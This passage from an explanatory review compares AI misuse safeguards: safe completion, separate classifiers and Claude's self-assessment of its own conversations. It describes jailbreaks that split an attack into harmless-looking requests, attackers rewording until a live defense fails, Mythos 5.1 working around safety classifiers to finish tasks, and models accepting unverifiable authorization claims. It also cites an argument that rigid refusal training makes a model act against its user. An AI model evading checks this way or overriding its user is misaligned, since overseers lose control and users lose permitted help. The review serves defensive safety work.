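| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General weaknesses of such locks and how to protect a room | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The third answer scores by far the highest, and it suits the manager and the guest without giving the thief a method. A model trained this way doesn't need to identify which of them is asking.

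OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with the older o3. It reports that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts, that its remaining failures were less severe, and that its answers were much more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI also found the benefits in controlled experiments.

With safe completion, a model can correctly label a request harmful and still answer it safely, so a mismatch between label and behavior is not always an error. If a gate misses a harmful request, the miss does less damage when the model's answer leaves out the dangerous part. Anthropic's exchange classifier also judges answers, but it can only stop an answer or let it continue, whereas the model can write a different one.

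An answer that is safe on its own can still contribute to harm. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible jailbreaks for Fable 5.1, and ten of them came from splitting an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In those ten, the testers never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Its safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. When an attack is split this way, no single exchange gives a classifier or the model enough evidence to recognize it.

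Some researchers keep a firm refusal boundary but make the refusals more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model's activations during generation so that it explains its refusals and offers constructive alternatives. This makes a wrong refusal less frustrating, but the system still has to decide which requests to refuse.

### Claude's review of its own conversations

Anthropic began using the model's judgment in a third way in June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it concerns, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. The user sees none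 of this, and the assessment doesn't become part of the later conversation.

Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation. A language model stores results for earlier tokens in what is known as the KV cache and uses them to write each new token. For a 10,000-token conversation, a separate classifier would have to process all of it plus the policy, while self-assessment reuses the cache and processes only the short instruction and a few tokens of output. Anthropic measured the extra computation at under 2%, according to iFeng's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). This largely answers a reader's objection to the BELLS study that a model monitoring itself would roughly double the computation.

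Claude was, however, specifically trained to assess itself. iFeng describes how a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments. Claude learned to imitate these, with the training error computed only on the assessment so that Claude didn't also learn to produce the harmful content before it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments with a valid format, the right flag, category, subcategory and refusal status, and a priority close to the stronger model's.

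### Agreement with a stronger classifier

At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues used the stronger classifier's verdicts in place of true labels, so these figures measure agreement with that classifier, even where it was wrong.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 900 of them along with 500 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78% of these 1,400 conversations and leaves 308 unflagged. Its true recall is 59% if all 308 are harmful and it also misses the 100 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Its true recall is 100% if all 308 are harmless and it catches those 100, but those 100 would count as false positives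 in the comparison.

Because harmful conversations are rare, a 1% false positive rate is too high for refusing requests. Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety team, according to iFeng. A harmless customer with 100 conversations a day would get one false flag on average, while a customer who used 20 of the 100 for scams would get about 16 flags. Grouping works less well for a security company whose ordinary work repeatedly looks suspicious, because its false flags would accumulate too.

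Agreement increased with model size, and iFeng reports that recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the assessment training, recall on the missing kind of harm hardly fell. For fraud, it ranged from 80% to over 90%. Fomin's probe had much lower recall on some left-out datasets. Claude probably did better because it had already learned what fraud is from the rest of its training. The test is also somewhat easier than Fomin's if the remaining categories have the same format and source of labels as the removed one.

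The improvement with size does not necessarily contradict *BELLS-O*, where more capable models from the same family did not detect more. Waibl and colleagues did no training and used clear-cut cases on which many models already scored near the top. A small model may recognize a plain request for malware as well as a large one does, yet still fail to follow a scam through a long conversation.

### Misuse that other methods missed

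Since June, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed and to improve its other classifiers. iFeng mentions one API customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, whom Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group that used Claude Code to automate investment scams in which the scammer first wins the victim's trust.

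These cases show that the method is useful, but not that it has high recall. A customer with 100,000 violations would have received 1,000 flags even from a classifier that caught only 1% of them. The other classifiers may not have covered these kinds of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several simultaneous classifiers, each for a particular type of harm. Self-assessment covers harm in general, so it can detect types for which nobody built a classifier. It can't measure how much misuse went undetected by all the methods.

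A review after the reply also comes too late to choose the policy for that reply. If Fable 5 has already explained how to build an exploit, a flag can't send the request to the fallback model or apply stricter rules to the answer. It can only affect what happens next, for example by limiting the account. Anthropic could hold back each answer until the review was finished, but then users couldn't read answers as the model writes them.

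Blocking would also reveal to attackers when they had been detected. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live defense, attack success fell only from 79% to 54%, according to iFeng, because attackers could keep changing their wording until an attack got through. Attackers don't get that feedback when the review runs in the background.

### Whether a separate gate is more independent

The main argument for a separate gate is that a jailbreak aimed at the model may not work on the gate. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment loses this advantage. If a prompt has persuaded the model to cooperate, the model has to recognize that it was persuaded while the prompt is still in its context. Fable 5.1's tendency to relax its limits during a long conversation makes this worry realistic. Anthropic also found rare cases in internal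 use where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers to complete a user's task, which a company can hardly rely on the model alone to report.

A classifier that is separate from the main model can still share some of its weaknesses. Anthropic's classifiers include prompted and fine-tuned Claude models, which may have the same blind spots as the model they guard. Conversely, the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ uses the guarded model's own activations, yet it often caught what a text classifier missed. Separate software doesn't guarantee that two safeguards will fail on different requests, so this has to be measured.

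How much a classifier adds to a model's own judgment depends on whether the two fail on the same requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 answered 5.33% of Anthropic's harmful test requests unsafely. Suppose a classifier with 95% recall screens those requests first. If its misses are independent of the model's, only 0.27% of harmful requests get an unsafe answer. If all its misses fall on requests that the model answers unsafely, it catches only about 6% of those requests, and 5% of all harmful requests still get an unsafe answer. An operator should therefore measure recall separately on the requests that the model fails to handle safely.

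### Cost, updates and context

Neither classifiers nor self-assessment has a clear advantage in computation anymore. The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ adds about as little as self-assessment does. A large general model that reads every conversation from the beginning adds much more.

A separate gate is easier to update than the main model because a developer can retrain a small classifier without risking changes to the model's other abilities. Changing written instructions is faster still, both for a prompted judge and, as Fable 5.1's system prompt showed, for a model's own refusals. Self-assessment probably can't be updated as quickly, because its instruction is short and Claude learned the rules in training. After a policy change, Anthropic would presumably need new assessments from the stronger model and another round of training.

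A separate classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, during which about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there. Refusals learned in training don't depend on routing traffic through a classifier, although a developer can train a version of the model without them.

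The model's clearest advantage over a classifier is that it already has the context. It can consider the user's purpose, earlier requests and its own answer without processing them again. But in an attack, the attacker writes much of that context. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A classifier that never sees such claims can't be misled by them, but it would also block a security tester who does have permission.

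Making the model itself refuse more firmly may also have drawbacks. simeon_c (2026) argues in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* that training a model to withstand persistent and sophisticated attackers can make it react badly to anything remotely connected with a forbidden subject, including by acting against its user's wishes. If so, a company might do better to train a less rigid model and rely more on a gate to resist attacks. The argument is based on one incident and an analogy with human trauma, and simeon_c reports no experiment comparing the two designs.
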